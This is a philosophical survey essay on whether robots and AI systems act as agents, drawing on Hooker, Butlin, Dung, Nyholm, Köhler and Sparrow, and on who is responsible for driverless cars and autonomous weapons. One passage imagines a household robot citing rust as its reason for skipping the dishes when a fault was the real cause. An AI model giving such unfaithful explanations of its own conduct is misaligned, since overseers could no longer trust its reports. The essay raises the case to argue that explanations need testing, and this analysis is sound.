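In *Interrogating artificial agency* (January 2025), Wong argues that judging whether something is an agent requires both behavioural and architectural evidence. A *behavioural* approach is like that of a field biologist who watches a strange creature and asks whether its behaviour makes sense only as that of an agent. An *architectural* approach is like physiology, and involves looking for the internal organisation that makes action possible. People who rely on behaviour alone attribute agency too readily. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz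 Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people attributed it even to moving geometric figures. People who rely on architecture alone tend to demand whatever humans or animals happen to have, such as language or a central nervous system. Wong adds that we would withdraw a claim of agency based on behaviour if we found no plausible internal basis for it.

Wong also distinguishes whether a system is an agent at all from which parts of its behaviour are actions. Philosophers mostly discuss the second question, because their example is healthy adult humans, whom nobody doubts are agents. With a robot, the first question has to be settled first. A car that brakes after a computation differs from one that brakes because an overheated chip has locked its brakes, but this difference doesn't yet show that the car is active in any substantial sense when it computes.

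Other accounts leave out what happens inside the robot. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, treats calling something an agent as a choice of model, which people make because it compresses a lot of detail and predicts well in a given context. Jackson and Williams (2021), in *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, define agency by interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, judged at some *level of abstraction*, which is roughly the amount of detail an observer takes into account. Both approaches are sensible for researchers who have to choose a model, but they are awkward as answers to whether the car acted. The cyclist gains a lot from treating the car as an agent and the engineer with the full log gains little, so the same braking might count as an action for one and not for the other.

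### Reasons a robot can give

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, defines an action as behaviour that has two kinds of explanation, so predictable behaviour isn't enough. One explanation is causal, in terms of biology or circuitry. The other presents the behaviour as the outcome of deliberation in which the agent puts forward reasons. A hiccup has only a causal explanation, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both, since one may have heard that it works and thought it worth a try. The reasons needn't be good, but they have to be coherent, and it has to be reasonable to attribute them to the agent. It isn't reasonable, for example, to suppose that a mosquito thought about its hunger and then chose somebody's arm.

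Hooker's main example is a household robot whose owner knows its program so well that, given enough time and computing power, she could predict everything it does. One day it does not wash the dishes. She asks why, and it answers that rust is forming in its joints and that washing up would make this worse. She asks how it knows, and it says that its mechanic found the rust at a check-up and advised it to avoid water until it has a rustproof coating. Hooker argues that if she can routinely talk with the robot like this, it is rational for her to regard it as an agent, however well she knows its program. Here he disagrees with Dennett, whom he reads as crediting a machine with free choice only once its behaviour is too complex to explain mechanically.

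But people sometimes give reasons that had nothing to do with what they did, and a robot could do the same. Suppose a fault in its arm kept the robot away from the sink, and when the owner asked why, its language software searched the maintenance records and gave the rust as the reason. The answer would be coherent, and the rust would be a good reason to leave the dishes, but it wouldn't be why the robot left them. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, the rust would be a *normative* reason (one that counts in favour of an action) but not a *motivating* reason (one for which someone acts).

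Davidson's proposal that the real reason for an action was a cause of it is still the most natural way to separate the reason a robot acted on from a reason it merely cites. Hooker is wary of causal theories of action, partly because reasoning is itself the result of prior causes, and partly because critics say it is hard to find an agent in a cluster of causes and effects when you look closely. But neither worry helps us separate the two kinds of reason in the case of the faulty arm.

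It also lets the owner test the explanation by paying for the coating and seeing whether the robot goes back to the dishes. If the robot still avoids the sink and gives a new explanation, she has learned that its explanations are a poor guide to its behaviour. Hooker could accept this test without adopting a causal theory, by saying that it is no longer reasonable to explain the behaviour by the rust. But then facts about causes determine which explanations are reasonable, and Hooker's view differs little from Davidson's. Since 2018, language models have made fluent explanations easy to produce, so checks like this matter more now.

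Hooker also argues, less plausibly, that unethical behaviour isn't action at all, because the reasons behind it are always incoherent. Someone who lies for convenience, for instance, commits herself to a policy that would defeat its own purpose if everybody followed it, since nobody would believe the lies. On this view, Anscombe's man at the pump isn't acting if he means to poison the people in the house, though most people would say that he is acting, and very badly. One can reject this part of the theory and still hold that agents are able to give reasons.

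The braking car fails the test as it stands, because it can't answer questions. Its log may contain the figures 0.1, 100 and 4, and an engineer can turn these into a reason, but then the engineer is the one giving it. If the manufacturer added a program that read the log and announced that the car braked because there might have been a pedestrian, the announcement would be true, but the car would brake exactly as it did before. It would be odd if adding the program turned its braking into an action. What matters in the household case is presumably that the robot's information about rust guides what it does, and such information could also guide a robot that never spoke.

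### Learning what leads to what

Engineers who work on reinforcement learning call their systems agents. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that these systems are agents, but that systems trained on labelled examples, known as supervised learning systems, are not. The argument starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that action is behaviour governed by thought. For example, a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. After a while, the state its visual system enters when it sees red pellets comes to cause pecking, because that state correlates with the presence of red pellets. Dretske regards the state as a kind of belief and the pecking as an action.

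Butlin objects that, by Dretske's conditions, an agent would include AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories. AlexNet learned from images labelled with the correct category. After training, an internal pattern that occurs with pictures of pandas leads it to answer "panda", which meets the conditions. But AlexNet isn't pursuing anything, and its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, what a system does affects the situation it faces next, and the learning takes account of this. For Butlin, agents are systems whose behaviour comes from a learning process sensitive to *instrumental value*, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later.

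One common method, Q-learning, shows how a machine can acquire this sensitivity. The system keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it calculates an error:

*R* + γ Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward the system has just received, Q(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards, usually a little below 1. The system raises its estimate for the action it took if the error is positive and lowers that estimate if the error is negative.

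This example uses invented numbers for the delivery robot that waits by the lift until somebody presses the buttons. The robot earns 10 for delivering a parcel, γ is 0.9, and every estimate starts at 0. We assume the robot corrects each estimate by the full error, which keeps the sums short.

- The robot follows someone into the lift and delivers the parcel. The error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so its estimate for following someone into the lift rises to 10.
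- On the next trip it waits by the lift and someone arrives. Waiting has earned nothing, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for waiting rises to 9.

If the robot could earn a reward of 2 immediately by leaving the parcel at reception, it would wait by the lift instead. Waiting brings no reward in itself, so the robot waits because of what waiting leads to. This is much of what people mean when they say someone does one thing in order to do another.

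On Butlin's account, cars can behave alike on the road though only some of them act. The car with the hand-written table of costs doesn't act. A network may supply the figure of 0.1, but that network probably learned as AlexNet did, and comparing the costs involves no learning. A car that learned when to brake from rewards over whole journeys does act, and it continues to act after engineers switch its learning off, because the earlier learning still explains what it does. If engineers used supervised learning to make a third car copy that one, it would brake at the same moment for the same plastic bag. But on Butlin's view it wouldn't be an agent, because its own training took no account of what braking leads to.

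History sometimes makes this kind of difference. A forged banknote can be physically identical to a real one and still be a forgery. But it is clear why people care about a banknote's history, and less clear why the cars' histories should matter when both cars would do the same thing in every situation from now on. Butlin replies that it would be hard for a test based only on what happens in the moment to distinguish AlexNet from a program that learned to play Atari games from rewards, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. That is a reason to look at how a system learned, but less clearly a reason to say that the copy isn't acting when it brakes.

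### Several dimensions, or one essential property

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, doubts that any single mark of agency is enough, and describes systems along five dimensions. The most basic is *goal-directedness*. In its minimal form, which is close to Dennett's idea, a system keeps seeking or maintaining certain states, and ascribing the goal to it helps predict what it does. Bacteria are goal-directed in this sense, but pocket calculators aren't. *Autonomy* is the ability to start behaving without a prompt and, at higher levels, to rely more on learning than on built-in knowledge. *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. *Planning* requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, a requirement Dung takes from Butlin. *Intentionality* is the ability to act for reasons.

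The car with the hand-written braking program does well on some of Dung's dimensions of agency and badly on others. For Dung, a high level of goal-directedness means representing how good or bad the outcomes are, representing which actions lead to them, and using both to calculate the best action. The car does this for a single choice, whereas a practised driver who brakes out of habit may not. The car also does well on efficacy, because nobody has to press the pedal for it. But it has learned nothing about what leads to what, so it has no capacity for planning in Dung's sense, and it has no reasons it could reflect on.

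Dung and Butlin disagree on that last point. In a later article, Butlin argues that systems which learn a model of their surroundings act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of what they do, given their goals, and act on those facts. Dung thinks this describes only the calculating form of goal-directedness. A person's brain steers her hand using calculations she can neither notice nor endorse, and nobody would call these her reasons. Dung proposes that a system owns its reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them, though there may be simpler ways to own them. This is demanding, but it concerns only one of five dimensions, so a cat that can't reflect in this way is still an agent.

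Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade systems for regulatory purposes. On scales that run up to 5, they give Waymo's driverless car 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and 2 for generality. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, gets 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. These scores are a reasonable guide to how closely people should watch a system, but they do not show that Waymo's car acts in a more literal sense than AlphaGo does.

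*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) returns to the search for one essential property, and proposes the ability to make counterfactual models, which means working out what would happen if one took a given action. The hand-written car has this ability in a very small way, since it calculates a loss of 100 for continuing, an action it then doesn't take. A car that learned by Q-learning alone might lack the ability, because it has a number for each action but needn't represent what the action would bring about. Of the two cars, only the Q-learning one passes Butlin's test, but the hand-written one seems to pass this test and the Q-learning one may fail it. So people who agree that some robots are agents can disagree completely about which ones.

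The disagreement may partly reflect the difference between acting and deciding. A system that works out where each alternative leads comes closer to deciding than one that just picks the highest number. The Q-learning car might therefore be the better example of acting in pursuit of a goal, and the hand-written car the better example of deciding.

Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, argues that systems become more like agents as they get better at keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour unified in purpose. He thinks accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked this. The invented car has one probability and one table, so it has nothing to reconcile. In a real car, one system might start merging into the next lane while a separate emergency system brakes. If the car simply follows whichever signal arrives last, it seems to contain two devices, neither of which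 is an agent. This fits the earlier observation that a driver would resist a sudden change to one of her goals because it is connected to so many others.

### Thermostats and vacuum cleaners

A thermostat has a target, a sensor and a switch. It appears to pursue a goal on the basis of a representation in a limited domain, which is all that basic agency requires. Dennett allows people to take the intentional stance towards it. As the philosopher Jonathan Bennett explains in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, this means saying that the thermostat closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and had a suitable belief about closing the switch. A critic will say that if thermostats act, the word "act" is so weak that it hardly matters whether robots act too.

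This objection applies more strongly to some accounts than to others. The vacuum cleaner in the table below maps a flat, compares routes and returns to its dock, using a method its programmers wrote.

| Account | Is a thermostat an agent? | Is the vacuum cleaner an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Nyholm's basic agency | Yes, if sensing the temperature counts as representing it | Yes |
| Dennett's intentional stance | Yes, but the stance adds little to knowing its design | Yes, with some gain in prediction |
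| Hooker's adduced reasons | No | No, since it gives no reasons |
| Butlin's instrumental learning | No, since it doesn't learn | No, since it didn't learn its method from rewards |
| Dung's five dimensions | At most minimally | Yes, at a low level |
| *Agency as a functional kind* | No | Perhaps, since it compares routes before taking one |

One reply is that agency comes in degrees and a thermostat has very little of it. *agency from a causal perspective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, applies this to freedom. A thermostat can choose only the heater's output, while most people can do and say a great many things. This may explain why calling a thermostat an agent sounds silly even if it is true. It won't persuade anyone who thinks a thermostat does nothing at all. They will say that the scale measures complexity, and that a large airport's heating system, with its thousands of sensors,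 is more complex than a thermostat but doesn't act any more than the thermostat does.

Flexibility gives a better answer because it provides a reason to exclude thermostats beyond their seeming too simple. Bennett points out in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that an animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different things it senses, and that no single chemical explanation covers just these cases. What they have in common is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. But the same mechanism explains every time a thermostat switches on, so talking about what the thermostat wants adds nothing to the explanation.

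By this standard the invented car does badly, because one comparison with the number 4 explains every time it brakes. A car does much better if it protects pedestrians by braking, steering round them, creeping past a parked bus and slowing down near a school. Its engineers may explain all of this by a single program that minimises expected loss, but they describe that program in terms of how bad outcomes would be and how likely they are, which is close to describing what the car wants and believes. The voltages involved in steering round a pedestrian may be no more like those involved in slowing near a school than those involved in parking.

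Butlin's requirement of learning also excludes ordinary thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin admits that this is a simple but unsatisfying justification for the requirement, and reports Dennett's question of why evolution or design couldn't do the same job as learning. Under the requirement, a heating controller would be an agent if it learned from rewards to come on at five so that the house is warm by seven. A newly hatched turtle that crawls to the sea without having learned anything apparently would not be, though it is much easier to believe that the turtle is doing something. Learning seems to matter as evidence of flexibility rather than as a condition in its own right. It is good evidence because a system that learns can find new ways to reach the same result.

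However flexible a car becomes, it may still have nothing at stake in what it does. A defender of the functional account has to say that an agent can act to bring about a result without caring about it. Ordinary examples don't settle this. Someone who doodles during a phone call has no stake in the drawing, but other things matter to her. Companies, which Pettit counts as agents, come closest to being agents that care about nothing, but the people who run them care a good deal about what the companies do. The people who build a driverless car and send it out on the road also care a good deal about what it does.

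## Who acts when a person sends a robot to do something?

A woman tells her driverless car to take her to the grocery shop. She chooses the destination, the manufacturer's engineers have determined how the car drives, and the car turns its own wheels. One could say that the car drove to the shop, that the woman drove there using the car, or that they did the driving together.

These answers conflict less than they seem to. A colonel who orders soldiers to blow up a bridge has destroyed the bridge, and so have the soldiers who laid the charges. Likewise, the woman may have used the car to get to the shop even if the car also did something. Responsibility comes up throughout this debate because philosophers have mostly wanted to know which description identifies who is responsible if the car hits somebody.

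### Raking leaves and robbing banks

Nyholm grants that cars and military robots have a supervised kind of agency, but denies that they exercise it on their own. He first compares two children. A girl who plays with her toys while her parents keep an eye on her is acting alone, because she plays on her own initiative. But when a boy rakes leaves because his father told him to, and the father checks that he does it properly, Nyholm counts the raking as something they do together. This holds even if the boy does most of the work, because the father set the goal and supervises how the boy pursues it.

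A driverless car resembles the boy with the rake. It doesn't choose to go to the grocery shop. Designers and lawmakers set its goals for safety and following traffic rules, and people supervise it. A military robot likewise serves the aims of commanding officers, who will stop using it if it performs poorly. Nyholm concludes that such robots collaborate with people, who have authority over them.

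To show what follows for responsibility, Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The robbery is the adult's idea. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. They rob the bank together, but we hold the adult responsible because she started and supervises the robbery and is the only fully responsible agent.

Nyholm assigns responsibility for cars and weapons in the same way. If the person in a car on autopilot watches the road and would take over when needed, that person is responsible, as Tesla said of its customers. If the manufacturer monitors the car and keeps updating it until it drives as the company thinks it should, the people who make and update it are mainly responsible. Officers are responsible for a military robot whose goals they set, and its designers share responsibility if they keep adjusting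 it to suit the officers. To find the responsible people, Nyholm suggests asking who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands roughly how it works. But there might be nobody to hold responsible if a robot appeared on a battlefield out of thin air, or if people lost control of one and couldn't switch it off.

This seems broadly right about who should answer for the robot, but it is less clear that it shows two parties acting together. One person can set another's goal and supervise the work without doing any of it. A taxi passenger, for example, sets the destination, can ask the driver to slow down and can end the trip whenever she likes, but only the driver drives the taxi.

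### What acting together takes

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that cars and weapons have supervised agency and objects only to the idea that they act together with people. Two friends who go for a walk are acting together, while two strangers who happen to walk side by side are not. Philosophers of action broadly agree that the friends have a shared intention, but they disagree about what that is, and Köhler checks whether any of the main accounts would cover a car. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who share an intention owe it to each other to do their part, and a car can't owe anybody anything. John Searle holds that each friend has an intention of the form "we intend to go for a walk". He regards such intentions as a basic biological phenomenon, which excludes computers.

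Michael Bratman's account offers Nyholm the best chance, because it builds shared intentions out of ordinary individual ones. Applied to the woman and her car, it requires the following:

- The woman intends that they drive to the shop, and so does the car.
- Each intends that they do this because of both those intentions, and by way of plans that fit together.
- All of this is common knowledge between them, so that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

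Köhler argues that the car could do its job perfectly without meeting even the first condition. It only has to intend to reach a certain address, while the woman intends to use it to get there. Adding a chain of command doesn't change this. Scott Shapiro has extended Bratman's account to groups in which one member gives orders and another fits his plans to them, but the members still have to share an intention. Köhler claims that most machines can do what people want without meeting these conditions, but he leaves open whether some machine could meet them.

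A car may need very little in order to brake. The invented car that brakes for a plastic bag does so without taking into account its passenger or anything she and the car are doing together, and it would brake the same way with cargo in her seat.

Nyholm could fairly reply that Bratman requires too much for people to act together. A three-year-old with a rake probably doesn't think about what her father knows she knows, yet the two of them seem to be clearing the leaves together. But she also waits for him to hold the bag open, notices when he stops, and complains that he isn't helping. These are signs that she sees the job as shared, and a car that merely has a destination shows none of them.

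Some robots come closer. Miller describes two men lifting a piano onto a truck. They act jointly because each lifts his end in order to get the piano onto the truck, each does so only if the other does, and both know this. Two soldiers who happen to fire at the same drone don't yet have what Miller calls a *collective end*, because although each wants it destroyed, either could destroy it alone. Robots that adjust to their partner's movements could replace one or both of the men with the piano. Miller denies that robots have intentions, but they have functions, and the functions of two robots can depend on each other much as the two men's ends do. Miller calls the result a "joint doing". When a man and a robot lift the piano together, the case is mixed. The man acts for an end, the robot carries out a function, and both are achieved when the piano is on the truck.

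"Collaboration" suits robots that work beside people better than robots that people send off to do something, though Nyholm groups the two together. A lifting robot that takes more of the weight when the person lifting with it shifts his grip comes fairly close to working with him. A car that carries a sleeping passenger doesn't, because nothing she does during the journey is part of the driving.

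Miller also doubts that people have authority over robots. An officer has a right to give a soldier certain orders, and he has a duty to obey them and can justify to her what he did. Somebody who types a command into a robot has causal control over it but no authority, because the robot has no duties. A footballer who stops at the whistle accepts the referee's right to stop the game, but a car that stops at an engineer's signal does not accept her right to stop it. Knowing who can send the signal still matters, because that person may be to blame for not sending it.

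### The robot as a working dog

If the woman and the car don't drive to the shop together, the obvious alternative is that she uses the car to get there. Köhler proposes this and adds that an instrument can be an agent. People use animals this way when they ride horses, keep cats to control mice or train dogs to find drugs. When a police officer sends a dog after a suspect, the dog chases and bites him, and the officer uses the dog to catch him. We don't need a theory of canine agency to ask whether she should have sent the dog.

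People already have rules for such cases. Those who train dangerous dogs must train them well, keep them controllable and tell buyers about the risks. Handlers must protect bystanders and must not set a dog on innocent people. Köhler thinks similar rules apply to those who make and use robots, but should be stricter because people have more control over a robot's behaviour than over a dog's. The rules depend on risk and control, whether or not the instrument is an agent. If a dog and an unpredictable machine each have a 5 per cent chance of harming a bystander, using one is no better than using the other. Köhler likewise explains the bank robbery by saying that the adult uses the child as an instrument. This captures part of what is so bad about her conduct, though it sounds cold.

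Both sides of the dispute about robot action can accept this proposal. A sceptic can say that the woman uses the car as she would use a hammer, and a defender of robot agency can say that she uses it as she would use a horse. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) treats autonomous weapons as executing targeting decisions that their human programmers have made, which suits the sceptic. That account fits a weapon whose programmers specified which radar signals to attack. It fits a weapon that learned from examples less well, because its programmers may never have considered anything like the object it attacks. They decided how the weapon should select targets, which is different from choosing this particular target.

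It may also be unclear whose instrument a robot is. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, considers a car that crashes halfway to the grocery shop. The passenger chose the shop and the company's software set the route, but passenger and company have separate goals and aren't on the same team. The answers to Nyholm's questions may then be different people. One person can stop the car, another can update it, a third is best placed to watch it, and it drives according to the preferences of a fourth. Nyholm admits such cases are difficult. De Jong thinks they can leave a gap in responsibility even after we have identified everybody involved.

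Part of the difficulty is what the philosopher John Danaher calls a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody is a suitable target. If we divide the blame among everyone involved with the car, the shares may be so small that even their sum seems too little for a pedestrian's death. We could instead hold the manufacturer responsible for every crash, but that may seem unfair if nobody there could have foreseen this one.

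De Jong's case is more of a problem for the idea that everyone involved acts together than for the idea that people use the car, because several people can use one thing for unconnected purposes. A riding school hires out a horse to earn a fee, and a customer rides it to the next village. If the horse bolts, we ask whether the school trained it properly and whether the customer frightened it, without assuming that they had a joint project. The trouble with adding up small shares of blame remains, but it doesn't seem to come from robot agency. As de Jong notes, ordinary cars also contain parts and software from many firms. If everybody took proper care and the risk was low, Köhler would call the crash an accident for which nobody is to blame. The victim's family may still want someone punished, but that doesn't show that anybody deserves punishment.

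### Agency as something people grant

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that people ascribe agency to one another in particular situations, and that doing so is inseparable from holding one another to account. They reject the assumption, shared by everyone discussed so far, that agency is a property a person or a machine has. They adopt two dimensions of agency from Enfield and Kockelman. *Flexibility* is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it to accomplish something and anticipate how others will react. *Accountability* means that others may praise or blame the behaviour, and that one may have a right or duty to engage in it.

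For example, someone who walks to the shop has all the flexibility and all the accountability. In a self-driving car, the software controls most of the movements, the company designed those movements, and people argue about whether the company or the person behind the wheel is answerable for a crash. On this view, several parties share the agency, so it would be a mistake to look for the one that really has it.

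Actor-network theory, associated with the sociologist Bruno Latour, spreads agency more widely still. It counts anything that makes a difference as an actor, even a hammer or a door closer, so the woman, the car and the traffic lights would all be actors in the trip to the shop. Timaite and Castelle think that this theory neglects power and accountability. Like Rehak, they worry that companies could use talk of machine agency to shift blame away from themselves. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief, makes the more modest claim that military AI creates "distributed agency" between people and machines, with more room for one or the other depending on the practice.

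The relational view is persuasive about how people share credit and blame, but it doesn't easily explain how they can be mistaken about who is acting. When bystanders find out that a woman in an office is driving a car by remote control, they conclude that they were wrong about who was driving, not that the agency has passed from the car to her.

Timaite and Castelle could answer that settled practices matter more than a bystander's guess. They give a real case of *social licensing* in California, which has both granted and revoked permission for driverless cars to operate. But if the state revoked a licence at midnight, a car halfway down the street would lose its permission to drive, and nothing else would take over the driving. So permission doesn't determine what is doing the driving, even if lawyers mostly care about permission.

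### Who answers for a weapon

Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each one, are the hardest case for these views. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, points out that old tanks sometimes stand in playgrounds for children to climb on. If a commander sent a weapon to destroy the tanks in an area, and it fired on one of these and killed the children on it, the question of who killed them would be much more pressing than the question of who drove to the shop.

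An earlier article by Sparrow (2007), *Killer Robots*, asks whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity. In Nyholm's summary, the argument rules out each candidate in turn:

- The programmers can't fully predict or control what the weapon will do, so blaming them would be unfair.
- The commander's orders don't fully determine what it does, so blaming the commander would be unfair too.
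- The weapon acts for reasons of its own, but it can't suffer, so punishing it or holding it responsible makes no sense.

Sparrow considers it wrong to use weapons that create a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

The first two steps are weak as they stand. Nyholm observes that someone who knowingly uses dangerous equipment controlled by a randomising algorithm can't predict what it will do either, and is responsible for the harm it does because she chose to use it. Köhler similarly calls it reckless to send an armed robot into combat if nobody can predict how it will carry out its task. In the playground case, whether the commander is to blame depends largely on what she knew. If her maps showed the playground, she is to blame. If tests had shown that the weapon attacks one harmless tank in twenty, and she sent it into a town anyway, she is probably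 still to blame. If long testing had found no such error and she had checked the area carefully, the attack looks like a terrible accident, as it would if a shell with no defect had gone astray.

Nyholm argues that the weapon's unpredictability would remove the commander's responsibility only if it came from a significant kind of agency in the weapon. A soldier's free choice to commit a crime can relieve the officer who sent him on patrol of responsibility, but largely because the soldier can answer for the crime himself. A dog's choice to bite doesn't relieve its handler in the same way. Sparrow's argument therefore seems to require a weapon with enough agency to remove the commander's responsibility but too little to be responsible itself.

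Critics also dispute the claim that punishing the weapon makes no sense. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that robots which have to tell combatants from civilians will sometimes make mistakes, so a useful one would need to respond appropriately to blame. But a robot could do that without deserving blame. Engineers could use reprimands as a training signal, and the robot would correct its behaviour without suffering anything the children's parents would recognise as punishment.

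The supervision Nyholm relies on is also harder to provide in war. Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly for situations where nobody can supervise them. Sparrow mentions submarines, which have to stop communicating to avoid detection, and air combat, which may become too fast for human reactions. The company Foundation has already sent robot soldiers to Ukraine for testing, and according to the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, they will need to make "fully autonomous decisions" when time is short. In such cases people can set the goal beforehand and review the results afterwards, but they can't watch the robot work as the father watches his son rake the leaves.

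Governments have responded by assigning responsibility to people in advance. The Cove, an Australian Army site, reports that a United States directive of January 2023 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise judgement over the use of force, and that under NATO's principles "clear human responsibility shall apply". Such rules can settle who must answer when a weapon kills children, but not whether the weapon itself acted.

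### "Killer robots" or "robots for killing"?

Many people feel it is wrong to leave killing to a machine, even if it never makes a mistake. Sparrow looks for a reason in Thomas Nagel's work on the morality of war. Nagel holds that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to a person must be "aimed at him as a subject", in a way he could recognise as directed at him. A soldier who shoots someone for being a combatant, and would not have shot a civilian, still treats both as people. When an autonomous weapon selects the target, that relationship seems missing, because in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

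But Sparrow observes that this treats the robot as the killer, when we could just as well regard it as a tool that the officer who launches it uses to kill people. In Sparrow's words, the choice is between "killer robots" and "robots for killing". If the officer kills with the robot, the relationship that Nagel requires can hold between her and her victims. She doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. It may not even be settled who they will be when she launches the robot, but the same is true when someone lays a landmine. Sparrow adds that this comparison may make people more uneasy about landmines rather than less uneasy about robots.

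Sparrow isn't entirely comfortable with calling the weapon a tool. The more its supporters praise its ability to make complex decisions without an operator, the harder it is to believe that it simply passes on the officer's intention. Still, Sparrow accepts that some autonomous weapons now in development will probably have no agency, and suspects that the argument about a responsibility gap depends on a more demanding kind of autonomy.

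Another reason to doubt the strong form of the objection from respect is that it assumes the officer killed no one, which doesn't follow from the robot's having killed people. Someone who hires an assassin intentionally does something terrible to the victim, even though the assassin fires the shot. If an autonomous weapon is an agent and kills people, the officer who sent it has likewise had them killed, and Nagel's principle applies to what she did. The objection would hold in its strong form only if the weapon's choice meant that the deaths were not her doing at all, as might be the case for an officer who sent a soldier on patrol and he committed an unauthorised massacre.

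Sparrow argues that if the officer kills with the robot, the objection has to rest on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because it expresses disrespect, even though it causes no suffering. What counts as mutilation depends partly on how people at the time understand it. Sparrow cites a survey that found great hostility to robots that are allowed to kill people, and interprets this hostility as a shared feeling that sending a robot to kill people treats them like vermin. The officer then does have a relationship with the people she kills, but a disrespectful one. Sparrow thinks this is enough to justify trying to ban such weapons.

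As the example of corpses shows, an objection can rest on convention and still be serious. But the survey respondents may have been picturing the robot as the killer, and Sparrow's fallback argument doesn't rely on that description. If they came to think of an autonomous weapon as something an officer uses to kill, they might be less hostile to it, which would weaken the objection.

Jenkins and Purves (2016), in a reply also called *Robots and Respect*, argue that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion. They add that where sending soldiers would be permissible, sending autonomous weapons instead is consistent with respect if it would kill fewer civilians. Sparrow's article answers this last point by saying that the objection is to the use of the weapons, not their effects. Mutilating corpses to frighten the enemy into an early surrender might save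 lives, but it would still be disrespectful.

The comparison with accepted weapons is harder to answer. Sparrow maintains that an officer who launches an autonomous weapon uses a different means of killing from one who launches a missile, even if the autonomous weapon fires the same missile. That may be so, but it doesn't explain why using an autonomous weapon is more disrespectful than using a landmine, which also kills whoever comes along, and Sparrow can only say that people see it as more disrespectful.

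The exchange continued in Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016). The full title of a further Sparrow essay, *Robots and Respect Revisited*, mentions a move from autonomous weapon systems to autonomous military operations. Such operations would be harder to describe as people killing with robots. If software chose where to attack and which weapons to send, it might be that no officer decided to launch a particular weapon. People would only have decided, perhaps months earlier, to let the software run the operation.

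### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections to how the weapon comes to attack someone. The first is that moral judgement can't be codified. No list of rules, however long, would give the right answer in every situation, so programmers can't give a weapon moral judgement by writing rules for it. The second is that a weapon can't act for the right reasons, even if it attacks only the right people.

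Suppose a soldier enjoys killing and joined the army to do it legally. He follows every rule and shoots only people whom a conscientious soldier would also have shot. Most of us would still rather he weren't there, though we couldn't name anyone he had wronged by his choice of targets. A weapon doesn't have his bad motive, but it also doesn't shoot a man because he threatens someone's life, or spare him because he is innocent. If this is a good objection to using the weapon, making it more accurate wouldn't answer it.

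Machine learning has weakened the objection about rules, since engineers can train a system on examples without writing the rules down. A year later, Jenkins and Purves themselves said that programs such as AlphaGo had made worries about machine "understanding" moot, because machines can outperform people whether or not they understand what they are doing. But war, unlike Go, doesn't end with a score that shows who performed better.

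Miller explains why war is harder. A robot can't detect innocence, so it needs a physical sign that usually goes with innocence, such as the lack of a rifle and a uniform. Spies and terrorists can change how they dress once they know which signs the robot uses, and there may be too few of them for a learning system to find a reliable pattern. The principles also depend on one another. For example, whether a risk to civilians is acceptable depends on whether the attack is necessary, which may depend on a battle somewhere else.

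The objection about reasons has a different problem, because it depends on the weapon's reasons being the ones that matter. People who object to landmines don't object that the mines explode for the wrong reasons. If an officer kills with an autonomous weapon, we should ask about her reasons, which may be good.

### Robillard's dilemma

Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) raises a similar difficulty for both the responsibility gap and the objection about reasons. He says that both arguments presuppose a weapon that makes genuine decisions without being morally responsible for them, which he finds incoherent. Either the weapon genuinely decides and is responsible, so there is no gap, or people made the decisions and are responsible for them. Robillard concludes that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. He prefers the second possibility in *What the present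 debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post based on the article, where he says that there are "no killer robots, just us". He thinks a world with machines that really decided would make far greater moral demands on us.

This is false of decisions in general, because the child in the bank robbery may decide which cashier to point the gun at without being responsible for it. If Robillard replies that the child's decision isn't genuine, his conclusion is only that weapons aren't moral agents.

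The dilemma works better against Sparrow's responsibility gap. Robillard overlooks agents that decide without being responsible, but familiar agents of this kind don't create a gap either. The adult is responsible for the robbery, and the handler is responsible for what her dog does after she carelessly lets it loose. If an autonomous weapon is like these agents, the commander is responsible for sending it, much as Köhler says.

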